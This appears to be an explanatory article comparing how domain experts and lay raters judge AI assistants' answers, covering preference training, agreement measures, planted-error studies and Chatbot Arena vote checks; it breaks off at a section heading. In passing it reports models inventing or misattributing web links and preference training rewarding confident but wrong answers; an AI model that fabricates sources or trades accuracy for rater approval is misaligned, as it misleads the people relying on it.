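# How domain experts and lay raters judge the answers of AI assistants

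## Who rates AI answers, and why does it matter whether the rater is an expert?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models, programs that generate text by predicting which words are likely to come next. Companies train these models further to answer questions and follow instructions, partly by having people judge their answers and adjusting the models to produce more of what those people liked. Popular public rankings of assistants use similar judgments.

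The people who rate AI answers range from users who click a thumbs-up to physicians paid by the hour. A domain expert is a rater with professional training in the subject of the answer, such as a physician rating a medical answer or a lawyer rating a legal one. Lay raters, who lack such training, include patients, ordinary users, and crowd workers, whom companies recruit and pay through online platforms. A lawyer who rates an answer about chest pain is a lay rater, because the label depends on the subject as well as the person.

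### From a rating to a trained model

The technique is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. "Preference training" is a plainer term that also covers its close relatives. Coyne (2026) describes four steps in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*. People rank several answers to the same question. If more than one person ranked the same answers, engineers combine the rankings, for instance by majority. They use the result to build a reward model, a second model that can score any answer. Then they adjust the assistant so that its answers score higher.

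InstructGPT, which OpenAI built in 2022 shortly before ChatGPT, is an example of these steps. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. A contractor ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. Each ranking was split into pairs, six from four answers and 36 from nine, and the reward model learned to give the preferred answer in each pair the higher score. The difference between two scores is the log odds that a contractor would prefer one answer to the other. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being preferred. With a one-point lead, the higher-scoring answer has about a 73% chance, and with a two-point lead about 88%. In the last step, the assistant answered prompts from a set of about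 31,000 that had no human labels, and the reward model scored its answers.

The identity of the raters matters so much because that last step turned the tastes of 40 people into a scoring rule for a product. Answers lose points for the kinds of errors those people reliably notice, but not for the kinds they cannot notice. Answers with errors they cannnotice may even gain points if such errors tend to arrive in a confident tone that the raters like. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had aligned the model to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their labelers and themselves.

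Some training does not rely on approval. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, revised September 2026), Lambert distinguishes preference training, which he describes as largely a matter of style, from training in which a program checks the result. Programs can check answers to many mathematics and coding problems but rarely legal or medical advice, so somebody has to judge that advice.

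### Who the raters have been

Lay raters came first and remain numerous. Lambert describes paid contractors, users who click the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in chat products, and visitors to Arena, a public site where people compare two answers and vote. Only users know what they wanted from an answer. Ouyang and colleagues concede that their labelers could only guess what the customers who wrote the prompts intended. But a person who asks whether a mole looks dangerous usually doesn't know, and so may not be able to tell whether the answer is correct.

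Companies have since moved part of this work to professionals. According to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language feature on AI trainers, people in the industry had begun to worry that chatbots trained on ratings sounded clever but were still too unreliable to be of much use. AI companies responded by paying professionals to write strict criteria for good work in their fields. This is a journalist's account of opinion in the industry, but hiring has moved the same way. In September 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI laid off about 500 people, a third of its annotation team and most of them generalists, according to The Week's *Elon Musk-led xAI fires around 500 Grok AI trainers* (2025). Gulf News' *Elon Musk’s xAI cuts 500 jobs in Grok shake-up* reports that the company said it planned to expand its team of specialist tutors tenfold.

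Mercor, a start-up that supplies experts to AI laboratories, was paying them more than $1 million a day in February 2026, its chief executive told Gold (2026) in *This doctor is training AI to do her job*. *The work of helping AI destroy work* (The Star, 2026) reports that by August it was paying 30,000 contractors over $4 million a day. One of the experts Gold interviewed, Alice Chiao, used to teach emergency medicine at Stanford. She asks questions from her own practice, wording them as a patient would and as a doctor would, and steps in when an answer seems misleading, alarmist or unsafe to her.

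Expert raters are expensive. The Swedish article *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, published by Dagens PS, gives Mercor's advertised rates as $110 to $250 an hour for physicians and $60 to $150 for lawyers, against about $31 for the average AI trainer. Raters hired through an expert platform are also not always experts in what they rate. A former journalist and content marketer in the 凤凰网 feature spent one Mercor assignment grading chatbot conversations for tone and for how well the chatbot followed instructions. Many of the conversations were apparently with people in Malaysia and Vietnam who were practising English. Even professionals who know how to check a claim may not have time to do it. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a communications specialist whose client slashed the time allotted to each task and withheld pay for work that ran over.

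### Visible and expert-checkable qualities

Suppose that someone asks whether the body gets rid of blood clots by itself, and an assistant replies with this invented answer:

> Yes, in most cases. Your body dissolves clots naturally over a few weeks, and blood thinners speed this up by breaking the clot apart. It's understandable to feel worried, but rest and plenty of water are usually enough.

Any reader can tell that the answer is direct, short, kind and easy to follow. These qualities, like tone and level of detail, are visible in the text itself. A reader needs domain knowledge to see that the answer is wrong to say blood thinners break clots apart (they keep a clot from growing while the body dissolves it), and to notice that it doesn't warn that a clot can travel to the lungs and that chest pain or breathlessness calls for emergency care. Accuracy, missing content and clinical or legal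 risk are therefore expert-checkable qualities. *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2023) describes a real case in which an expert caught this mistake about blood thinners.

Whether a rater needs expertise can depend on the task. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors flag invented facts in summaries, which they could do without medical training by carefully comparing each summary with its source text. The same contractors also answered yes or no to whether a response "gives harmful advice", and judging that for a question about drug doses takes knowledge that most of them presumably lacked. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists preferences for longer answers and for fluent but wrong ones among the common errors in preference data, and recommends fact-checking and expert labels to counter the second.

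Lay raters can provide some evidence more directly than experts can, so they shouldn't be treated as simply cheaper, worse experts. Coyne points out that a judgment can be evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. A rater judging a fact must be in a position to know it, but a representative group needs no special qualification to show what its community thinks. For example, patients can report whether they understand a paragraph, while a cardiologist can only estimate whether they will.

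### Four forms of judgment

A pairwise preference records which of two answers to the same question is better. It is quick, and reward models usually learn from it. Some interfaces let raters say how much better on a scale of five or eight steps, but Lambert notes that engineers generally reduce this to a winner and a loser before training. When both answers are dangerous, a pairwise preference still marks one as better and doesn't record the danger.

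With a rating scale, the rater scores each answer separately, say from 1 to 7. The score shows whether an answer is good or merely the better of two poor ones, though two raters who think equally well of an answer may give it different scores.

In error marking, the rater highlights each fault in the text. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, used this method for translations, with professional translators labelling each error by type and severity. The penalty was 5 points for a major error, 1 for most minor ones, 0.1 for a minor punctuation error and 25 for a passage too garbled to analyse. Because each error is labelled, a reader can see whether a translation lost points for meaning or for punctuation.

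Before grading begins, a rubric's author lists what a good answer to the question should contain or avoid and assigns points to each item. A grader then checks the answer against the list. According to Gold, Mercor's experts consult colleagues in their field before they settle their rubrics. The grader can be someone other than the author, or an automated judge, which is a language model that grades in place of a person.

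### Measuring agreement

To tell whether experts agree with lay raters, we first need to know how much the members of each group agree among themselves. The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of cases in which two raters give the same verdict, but raters sometimes agree by chance. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, therefore recommend measures that correct for chance. Cohen's kappa is the standard one for two raters.

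Take two raters who compare the same 100 pairs of answers. They agree on 80, and each picks answer A 70% of the time:

| | Rater 2 picks A | Rater 2 picks B |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 picks A | 60 | 10 |
| Rater 1 picks B | 10 | 20 |

If the two chose independently, both would pick A in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of cases and both would pick B in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. Chance agreement is therefore 0.58. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most that was possible beyond chance:

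kappa = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.22 / 0.42 ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Researchers often call values between about 0.4 and 0.6 moderate, but that range is only a convention. The same 80% agreement can produce very different kappas. If each rater picked A half the time, kappa would be 0.60, but if each picked A 90% of the time, it would be about −0.11, slightly worse than chance. For larger groups of raters, researchers can use Fleiss' kappa when every rater sees every item and Krippendorff's alpha when they do not.

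For numerical ratings, many medical studies report the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers rather than from differences between raters or random error. If the answers account for a variance of 3 and everything else for a variance of 1, the intraclass correlation is 3/4, or 0.75. The figure can change a great deal depending on whether constant gaps between raters count as disagreement, such as when a physician scores every answer exactly one point lower than her colleague. It can also change a great deal depending on whether a study reports the reliability of a single rater or of an average over several, which is higher. A value of 0.75 for the mean of three raters corresponds to only 0.50 for each alone.

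InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, which is a kappa of roughly 0.45 if chance alone would have produced 50%. Agreement also depends on how people are asked to judge. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 computer science students judge the same answers once in pairs and once singly. On pairs, two students gave the same verdict 59% of the time, with a kappa of 0.40. A student's single ratings matched that student's own pairwise choices just 60% of the time. Professional translators who mark errors reach an agreement of about 0.58 for English to German and 0.41 for Chinese to English, which *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) describes as significantly better than rating scales yield. So if experts fill in a rubric while patients pick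 the answers they prefer, some of the difference between the two groups will come from the rating method.

High agreement also doesn't prove that the raters are right. Kraus and Kroll retell how researchers classifying television programmes by violence worked so hard for consistent labels that they put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Similarly, a hundred crowd workers could all rate the blood-clot answer above as excellent and be wrong.

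### Three study designs

Studies of expert and lay judgment differ in who saw which answers, and readers often lose track of this.

Comparisons of experts and lay raters are most informative when both groups rate the same answers. In an early example from machine translation, Freitag and colleagues had crowd workers and professional translators rate the same Chinese-to-English translations on the same scale from 0 to 6. The crowd workers gave their highest average, 5.11, to a machine system. The professionals gave that system 3.98 and rated both human translations highest, at 4.34 and 4.29. In summarisation, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports that its authors agreed with one another about 60% of the time on the best of four summaries, but with hired labelers only 46% of the time. Because both groups rated the same texts, such gaps must come from the raters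 or their working conditions. Those conditions differed in the translation study, where six professionals each rated thousands of passages while 70 crowd workers shared the job, and each passage got three professional ratings but only one from the crowd. A gap by itself also doesn't show which group is right, which takes something like marked errors that others can inspect.

Other studies compare groups that rated different answers. Xu and colleagues compared the reasons their experts gave for preferring one answer to another with reasons crowd workers had given in an earlier project. They acknowledge that the two groups judged different questions, and the answers also came from different systems. Such a comparison can suggest what each group pays attention to, but it cannot establish how large the difference between them is, because experts who mention factual errors more often may have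 seen more of them.

Many studies have only one group of raters. If a panel of physicians prefers an assistant's answers to those of other physicians, that is good evidence of what physicians value, but it doesn't show what patients would have chosen. The InstructGPT study relied on lay raters instead. Ouyang and colleagues also recruited new labelers who had produced none of the training data and who liked the model about as much as the original labelers did. But the new labelers came from the same vendors, so the result shows that the preference extends to similar raters. A physician might have rated the medical answers quite differently. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* calls it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same pool of people whose labels trained it, since a high score then shows that the model has learned to please them, but not that their judgments capture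 what its makers care about.

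## What do experts look for in a long answer that crowd workers do not?

Crowd workers did much of the early rating of long AI answers, even when the answers were about physics or law. In 2023, Xu and colleagues had experts do the rating and explain their choices. They hired 13 experts through Upwork, with one to three each in biology, physics, chemistry, economics, law, technology and history. Each had at least a bachelor's degree in the field and some work experience in it, for instance as a teacher. The experts weren't necessarily leading specialists, and at $3.25 a question they earned far less than Mercor now advertises for professionals.

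Xu and colleagues collected 260 expert judgments on 140 pairs of answers. For each judgment, an expert read two answers to a question, chose the better one and wrote a paragraph explaining why, which took 15 to 30 minutes.

### Which answers the experts preferred

The questions came from two Reddit forums, Explain Like I'm Five and AskHistorians, where volunteers write answers and readers vote on them. Of the answer pairs, 75 paired a highly upvoted human answer with one by GPT-3, an OpenAI model that predates ChatGPT. The other 65 each had two human answers, one more popular than the other. Averaged over the seven fields, the experts preferred GPT-3's answer to the human one 61.8% of the time, and the more popular human answer to the less popular one 62.4% of the time.

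Sachdeva, Song and colleagues (2024) ran a similar comparison with GPT-4 and 698 questions, and published the results as the HaluQuestQA dataset. They recruited three experts per field through Prolific, a platform for research participants. The experts preferred the model's answer 80.7% of the time.

| Field | Experts preferring GPT-3 to a human answer (Xu and colleagues) | Experts preferring GPT-4 to a human answer (Sachdeva and colleagues) |
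|---|---|---|
| Biology | 53.3% | 75% |
| Physics | 65% | 67% |
| Chemistry | 50% | 78% |
| Economics | 90% | 86% |
| Law | 90% | 84% |
| Technology | 60% | 84% |
| History | 24.4% | 91% |
| Average of fields | 61.8% | 80.7% |

Some of the GPT-3 percentages rest on very few judgments. The 90% in law comes from one expert, who chose GPT-3 in nine out of ten pairs, yet law counts as much towards the average as history, where three experts judged 15 pairs each. If every judgment counts equally, the experts preferred GPT-3 in 78 of 145 cases, or 54%.

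The two studies differ most on history, and a better model is only one possible reason. In Xu and colleagues' study, the human history answers averaged 356 words and GPT-3's about 85, whereas Sachdeva and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to match the length of the human answer. Sachdeva and colleagues also took their questions from Explain Like I'm Five, while Xu and colleagues presumably took their history questions from AskHistorians.

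Experts in other fields also tended to prefer longer answers. Always picking the longer answer would have matched 68% of the experts' choices in Xu and colleagues' study. Xu and colleagues also applied this rule to crowd workers' choices in WebGPT, a 2021 OpenAI project that taught GPT-3 to search the web and cite what it found. The rule matched 52% of choices between a human answer and a model's, and 57% of choices between two model answers. Experts may therefore like long answers at least as much as crowd workers do, although longer answers may also contain more of what experts want.

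### The reasons the two groups gave

WebGPT's crowd workers could add comments explaining their choices, and Xu and colleagues compared these with their own experts' explanations. They sampled 50 explanations from each group, all about choices between a human answer and a model's. For each explanation, they noted which of nine qualities the rater mentioned and which decided the choice.

Experts mentioned factual accuracy 36 times and crowd workers 20 times. Completeness decided the choice 12 times for experts and six times for crowd workers. Ease of understanding was decisive equally often in both groups, and more often than anything else. Crowd workers were much more likely than experts to choose an answer for its conciseness or its specific detail. One preferred an answer about austerity because it was "much more concise". Another preferred a long explanation of why the solar system is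 flat that included details about Pluto and the asteroid belt. The other explanation correctly named the conservation of angular momentum as the cause, but this rater found it too brief and simplistic.

With only 50 explanations per group, some of these differences could be due to chance. If both groups were equally likely to mention accuracy, a gap as wide as 36 to 20 would appear in well under 1% of samples of this size. If they were equally likely to mention completeness, a gap as wide as 12 to 6 would appear in more than 10%. These figures slightly overstate the strength of the evidence, because the 50 expert explanations came from at most 13 people.

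A more serious problem, as the first section explained, is that the two groups didn't judge the same answers. An experimenter can control which errors raters see by planting them in the answers, as Minghao Wu and Alham Fikri Aji did in 2023.

Experts were also prompted in ways that the crowd workers were not. Xu and colleagues' form listed points for experts to compare, including whether each answer covered every part of the question and whether it contained factual mistakes. An expert who found a mistake had to quote it, explain it and, if possible, link to a reference. The list did not include conciseness or specific detail, which experts cared about less. The crowd workers' comments in WebGPT were optional and averaged 46 words, while the experts' explanations averaged 174, so experts had far more room to mention things. The form probably affected what experts mentioned more than what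 decided their choices. But there is also less evidence about the deciding factors, which for completeness consists of 12 cases against six.

Crowd workers had one advantage, which was that they could see the documents WebGPT had cited. They mostly judged accuracy by checking answers against those documents. One worker pointed out that an answer called pi bonds the weakest kind of chemical bond when its sources only called them weaker than sigma bonds. So a lay rater with the right documents can catch some factual errors, but this method doesn't help when a document is wrong or when no document covers a claim.

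### Factual errors

To find out which faults experts see, Sachdeva and colleagues had them highlight every faulty passage in both answers, much as the translators in the first section marked errors. The experts sorted the faults into five types:

- a false assumption in the question itself
- a factual error
- irrelevant material
- missing content
- an unhelpful example, analogy or link

The experts marked about 1,800 passages. For example, one human answer called uranium a fairly rare element when explaining why some countries can't build nuclear weapons. The expert marked this as false and cited the World Nuclear Association. A reader without the expert's knowledge would have had little reason to doubt the claim.

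For factual errors, irrelevant material and missing content, Sachdeva and colleagues then gave each answer a score:

score = 1 − (sentences with a marked fault ÷ all sentences)

An answer with factual errors in two of its ten sentences scores 0.8 for factual accuracy. GPT-4 and the human writers both scored high on accuracy and relevance but lower on completeness and references. For instance, GPT-4 invented web links or gave incorrect ones. The experts therefore mostly criticized problems other than false statements, at least in answers to everyday questions from a Reddit forum.

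In technology and economics, experts also found false assumptions in about 40% of the questions. One person asked how prisoners become so muscular on terrible food, and the expert objected that not every prison serves terrible food. Lay raters may find this kind of fault especially hard to notice, since someone who shares the assumption is unlikely to object when an answer accepts it. But HaluQuestQA had no lay raters, so it can't show how many of the marked faults they would have missed.

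Experts can also approve of an answer without being sure that all of it is true. For *EXPERTQA*, Malaviya, Lee and colleagues (2023) asked 484 people in 32 fields to write questions from their own work and judge the answers. All had formal education and at least three years of experience in their field. One question was about the stage and treatment of a 48-year-old woman's oesophageal cancer, and another about singing exercises for a teenager whose voice had stayed high after puberty. These raters were both experts and users, so they knew what they wanted from an answer and often knew enough to check it.

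In a study by Malaviya and colleagues, experts rated each answer for usefulness and then each sentence for correctness. They found 87% to 89% of GPT-4's answers useful, but across the six systems tested, they marked only just over half of all sentences "definitely correct". The remaining sentences were not necessarily wrong, because the scale also allowed "probably correct" and "unsure". In many fields, experts considered more than 85% of sentences correct. The researchers suggest that experts may find it hard to be highly confident in a short time. Participants could also ask about things they were curious about, so some may not have known the answers.

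The same experts were less satisfied with the systems that searched for documents before writing from them, finding 73% to 80% of those answers useful, even though the citations supported the answers more completely. When GPT-4 produced links without searching, it usually chose plausible websites, such as nih.gov for a medical claim, but more than 60% of the time the linked page was about something else. In medicine, experts gave the sources of about 51% of claims less than their top reliability rating. A link to a respected institution can reassure anyone. A lay rater who opened the link could often see that the page was off topic, but might not be able to tell whether a relevant page was reliable.

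### Missing content

One of Xu and colleagues' experts compared two explanations of why men go bald on top but not at the sides. The model's answer named a hormone, as well as sun exposure and other environmental factors. The human answer offered only one theory, scalp tension. The expert chose the model's answer because it covered more causes, but noted that both had left out genetics, the main one. A reader who doesn't know that baldness is largely hereditary can't notice that omission.

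The example also shows a risk in rewarding completeness. Exposure to the sun is a doubtful explanation of ordinary male baldness, so the model may have gained credit for adding a second cause that is wrong. Experts are better placed than lay raters to catch this, but they may not apply what they know.

Lay raters can notice an unanswered part of the question or an unexplained term, but they are unlikely to notice a missing cause, exception or warning they have never heard of. In HaluQuestQA, an expert objected that an explanation of copyright and trademarks mentioned only music, lyrics and album covers, when copyright protects many other creative works. That objection requires some legal knowledge, but Sachdeva and colleagues also report complaints that almost any careful reader could have made. One answer about spam calls only hinted at why nobody was doing much about them, although the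 person had explicitly asked. A different answer used the term "supersampling" without explaining it clearly.

Larger datasets suggest that lay people do reward completeness when they can see it. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) combined 1.3 million comparisons of long answers, mostly from votes by users of Reddit, Stack Exchange and Arena. It scored nine qualities in a sample of about 5,000 pairs and calculated how well differences in each quality predicted the preferred answer. Coherence and completeness were the strongest predictors. Factual accuracy, conciseness, fluency, specific detail and the use of examples were moderate predictors.

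These results are hard to compare with Xu and colleagues' counts. Software, including language models, scored the qualities, so an answer that only looked thorough could score high on completeness. Many Stack Exchange voters know the subject well, and the sample included a few hundred expert judgments, but Jahan and colleagues report one set of weights for everybody, so we can't tell whether accuracy would have counted for more among experts alone. Their results do make it unlikely that lay raters are indifferent to completeness, as the 50 WebGPT comments might suggest.

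### What experts and lay users ask for

When people explain why they chose an answer, their reasons depend on which answers they were shown. Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, instead asked people what a good answer should contain. They interviewed five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten lay users who had received help from a dietitian or tutor. Each person considered three requests in one field. In one request, a woman with Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the gut, asked for dietary advice. Participants wrote criteria from the request alone, then again after reading three AI answers. Five language models did the same.

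Some of the dietitians' criteria set exact thresholds. One dietitian would recommend only breakfast cereals with less than 20% of the recommended daily limit for added sugar and at least 10% of the daily value for fibre and for protein. A lay user considering the same request wanted the answer to list every ingredient and all the nutrition facts. Only the dietitian's criterion lets a grader decide whether a particular cereal is a good recommendation.

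For a request about weight loss, a dietitian ruled out ketogenic diets and intermittent fasting, while a lay user wanted examples of foods high in protein and low in sugar. One of the models wrote a criterion similar to the dietitian's, that the response should advise against "any potentially harmful or unsustainable diet plans", but a grader can't apply it without already knowing which diets are harmful. The mathematics criteria differed in the same way. A teacher wanted an explanation to include the standard form of a quadratic equation, ax² + bx + c, while a model wrote that the response should state the quadratic formula correctly.

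In nutrition, the average numbers of criteria per person were as follows:

| Subject of the criteria | Dietitians, before seeing answers | Dietitians, after | Lay users, before | Lay users, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of a diet | 1.2 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Follow-up questions to the user | 2.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Dietary information | 5.0 | 4.2 | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| Ease of understanding | 0 | 4.2 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
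| Visual formatting | 0 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 |

Lay users wrote no criteria about whether a diet was safe, and those in the mathematics group wrote none about whether mathematical concepts or terminology were correct. They may well have taken both for granted, since someone who consults a dietitian doesn't usually ask for safe advice. But if developers graded answers only against these criteria, a dangerous diet could still get full marks.

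Dietitians also wanted the assistant to ask about a person's dietary history, state of mind and preferences before giving advice, because correct advice can fail if the person won't follow it. Xu and colleagues' experts and WebGPT's crowd workers could not have raised this in the same way, since they were choosing between two finished answers.

Experts can care about presentation as well as facts, sometimes more than lay people do. Dietitians wrote no criteria about ease of understanding before reading any answers, but afterwards they wrote an average of 4.2, more than twice as many as lay users. One dietitian wanted the answer to avoid the term "glycemic index", while a model added a criterion that the answer should explain how refined grains relate to it. Similarly, a teacher wanted a hint to stop after the first step so that the student could work on it, while a model's criterion required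 a step-by-step breakdown of what came next. Dietitians and teachers explain things to lay people for a living, so knowing what a client or student can absorb is part of their expertise. Experts who write mainly for other experts might care less about ease of understanding.

Szymanski and colleagues had five people per group, so they can show what kinds of criteria each group produces but not how common those criteria are. An expert's criterion can also be a rule of thumb rather than an established standard. For the Crohn's request, one dietitian wanted the answer to set a daily fluid goal of half an ounce per pound of body weight, or 75 ounces (about 2.2 litres) for someone who weighs 150 pounds. Other dietitians might not use that rule.

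Writing such criteria is also demanding. In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026) followed a university team for 12 weeks as it built a chatbot to advise teachers. The teaching experts helped write the evaluation criteria, but they tired of repetitive tasks, and their limited knowledge of AI made the criteria hard to design.

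### Comparisons with newer models

A limited search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that uses current assistants to repeat Xu and colleagues' comparison of reasons. The counts of 36 and 20 therefore describe reactions to models based on GPT-3, and both groups may have different complaints about today's answers. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, examined tools that search the scientific literature and write long reports, and observed that these strayed off topic more often than they made things up. They hired five experts, four in computer science and one in mathematics, and no lay raters. The experts needed 45 to 50 minutes to rank three reports. How well they knew the specific subject of a question affected their judgment, so a label such as "computer scientist" can cover important differences in expertise.

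Some recent studies have both groups rate answers, but on different criteria. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten lay people rated the same AI answers to 30 medical questions from Reddit. The physicians rated accuracy, completeness and potential harm, among other things, while the lay participants rated how easy the answers were to understand and act on and how trustworthy they seemed, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable. *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation* (2025) used the same procedure for crowd workers and experts, but the experts were three of the paper's authors rather than specialists in the subjects of the answers.

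More direct evidence comes from questions about technology-facilitated abuse, such as a partner using someone's phone to track them, where bad advice could put people in danger. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) reports that experts considered 22 of the AI answers perfect. Other participants rated how confident they felt about the answers and how difficult the answers were to follow, and their ratings of the perfect answers didn't differ significantly from their ratings of the rest. There was no clear sign that they could tell which answers experts had found fault with, although with so few answers, a modest difference could have gone undetected.

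## Do rankings change when experts do the voting?

If lay raters miss errors that an expert would catch, a public ranking based on their votes could put the wrong assistant first, or it could get the order right but understate the differences between good and bad assistants. Telling these cases apart takes some understanding of how votes become a ranking.

### From votes to ratings

Many AI rankings use Elo ratings, which come from chess. The gap between two ratings gives the share of comparisons that each model should win:

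expected win rate of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

Two models with equal ratings should each win 50% of the time against each other. A 100-point lead corresponds to a win rate of 64%, and a 400-point lead to 91%. These win rates depend only on the gap between ratings, so a rating of 1,100 on one leaderboard can't be compared with 1,100 on another.

Models typically start at 1,000, and each vote moves points from the loser to the winner:

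change in rating = K × (result − expected win rate)

The result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. K sets how far one vote can move a rating. If K is 32, the winner of an even match gains 16 points, while a model rated 400 points above its opponent gains about 3 for a win and loses about 29 for a loss.

Elo updates the ratings after each vote, so the order of the votes can affect the outcome. Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2025) warn in *Ranking Unraveled* that Elo often produces inconsistent and unstable rankings of language models. Many leaderboards therefore use the Bradley-Terry model, which uses the same curve to convert rating differences into win probabilities but finds the ratings that best fit all the votes at once. InstructGPT's reward model was trained on pairs of answers in essentially the same way, and one point on its scale equals about 174 Elo points.

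Small gaps between models may not mean much because the ratings are uncertain. Arena now shows, next to each model's rank, the best and worst ranks it could have given the uncertainty in all the ratings.

### Answers with planted errors

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) used Elo ratings to measure how much different faults lower an answer's rating. They took 40 general questions, such as how to deal with stress, and had GPT-4 write 12 versions of the answer to each, six of about 100 words and six of about 50. At each length, one version was correct, three had factual errors and two had language errors. They checked every answer by hand and edited it where necessary. Minor factual errors were mostly invented names or wrong numbers, while major ones included bad advice. For example, one answer about stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing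 and yoga.

The researchers then treated the 12 versions as competing models. They paired each version with every other, in both orders, and had 377 American crowd workers judge the resulting 5,280 comparisons. Another 20 people judged 200 of these comparisons with the same instructions. Wu and Aji call these 20 people experts, but chose them for having at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, not for their knowledge of the questions' subjects. They were closer to well-educated lay raters than to domain experts, so "graduates" is a more accurate name.

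In one part of the study, raters judged accuracy separately from other qualities. The crowd workers gave short correct answers an accuracy rating of 963 and short answers with several major factual errors 955. The expected win rate of the correct answer is therefore:

1 / (1 + 10^((955 − 963) / 400)) = 1 / (1 + 0.955) ≈ 0.51

A crowd worker asked which of two answers was more accurate would choose correctly about 51% of the time, barely better than chance. A preference for some other quality can't explain this, since the question was only about accuracy.

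When raters simply chose the better answer overall, the ratings were as follows:

| Version of the answer | Crowd workers, long | Crowd workers, short | Graduates, long | Graduates, short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 970 | 1162 | 1029 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 | 1002 | 1137 | 964 |
| About three minor factual errors | 1032 | 952 | 1024 | 873 |
| About three major factual errors | 1025 | 937 | 892 | 832 |
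| Spelling errors | 1041 | 941 | 1138 | 986 |
| Grammatical errors | 1015 | 921 | 1108 | 855 |

Both groups ranked the long correct answer first, but they disagreed about how much major errors matter. Given a long answer with major errors and a short correct one, crowd workers would be expected to choose the long one 58% of the time, and graduates the correct one 69% of the time. If these two kinds of answer had come from different assistants, the groups would have ranked the assistants in opposite orders.

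The graduates had weaknesses too. They rated a long answer with one minor factual error above a short correct one, 1137 to 1029. When they judged helpfulness separately, they rated long correct answers 229 points above short correct ones, compared with a gap of 62 for the crowd workers. That isn't necessarily a mistake, because 100 correct words may well help more than 50. The graduates' stronger preference for length was clearest for helpfulness, but in the overall comparisons Wu and Aji found them less biased towards longer answers than the crowd workers.

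Graduates and crowd workers both struggled to notice language errors, even when judging only language. Given a long correct answer and one with spelling errors, graduates would be expected to choose the correct one about 60% of the time and crowd workers about 55%.

The graduates' ratings are much less certain than the crowd workers'. Each version appeared in about 33 of the graduates' comparisons, compared with 880 of the crowd workers', and with only 33 comparisons, chance can easily shift a rating by 60 points. The 270-point gap between the graduates' ratings of long correct answers and long answers with major errors is too large to dismiss as chance, but the 137-point gap behind the reversal is less certain.

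Attention may also explain more of the difference between the groups than knowledge does. People don't need medical training to doubt that drinking ten cups of coffee a day cures stress. Graduates spent about two minutes on each comparison, whereas crowd workers could submit a verdict after 20 seconds.

### Checking the votes on Chatbot Arena

Arena, which started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, has far more voters. Visitors ask their own questions and vote without knowing which models answered. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) report in *Chatbot Arena* that the site collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users in roughly its first nine months. They expected most of these users to be hobbyists and researchers interested in language models, so Arena's voters were probably not typical of the general public.

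To check the quality of the votes, Chiang and colleagues randomly selected 160 battles between GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 13B, and between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Graduate students at Berkeley judged the same answers without knowing which model had written them. They had instructions to check facts carefully, for instance with a search engine, and took three to five minutes per battle. GPT-4 Turbo's win rates were:

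| Opponent | Arena users | First student | Second student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 81.2% | 89.4% | 86.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.3% | 82.5% | 89.4% |

The students preferred the same model as the users, but by a wider margin. Converted to Elo points, GPT-4 Turbo's lead over Llama 2 was about 250 among users and 330 to 370 among students, and its lead over GPT-3.5 Turbo was about 200 among users and 270 to 370 among students. Since the questions and answers were the same, the difference must come from the voters and how they worked.

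Users' votes matched those of a given student 73% to 83% of the time, while the students matched each other 79% to 90% of the time. Chiang and colleagues attribute the users' lower agreement mostly to users who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. They conclude that the crowd's votes are of decent quality, which seems fair for telling a strong model from a weak one. But GPT-4 Turbo was so far ahead of both opponents that experts were unlikely to reverse the ranking. The check didn't compare any models of similar strength, which are the ones leaderboards mostly have to separate and where a few overlooked errors could change the order.

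These students were called "experts" because they checked facts, not because they were trained in the subjects users had asked about. Researchers often used the label loosely at the time. For example, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) describes its 58 labelers as "expert-level" because most of them were graduate students.

### Leaderboards for clinicians and researchers

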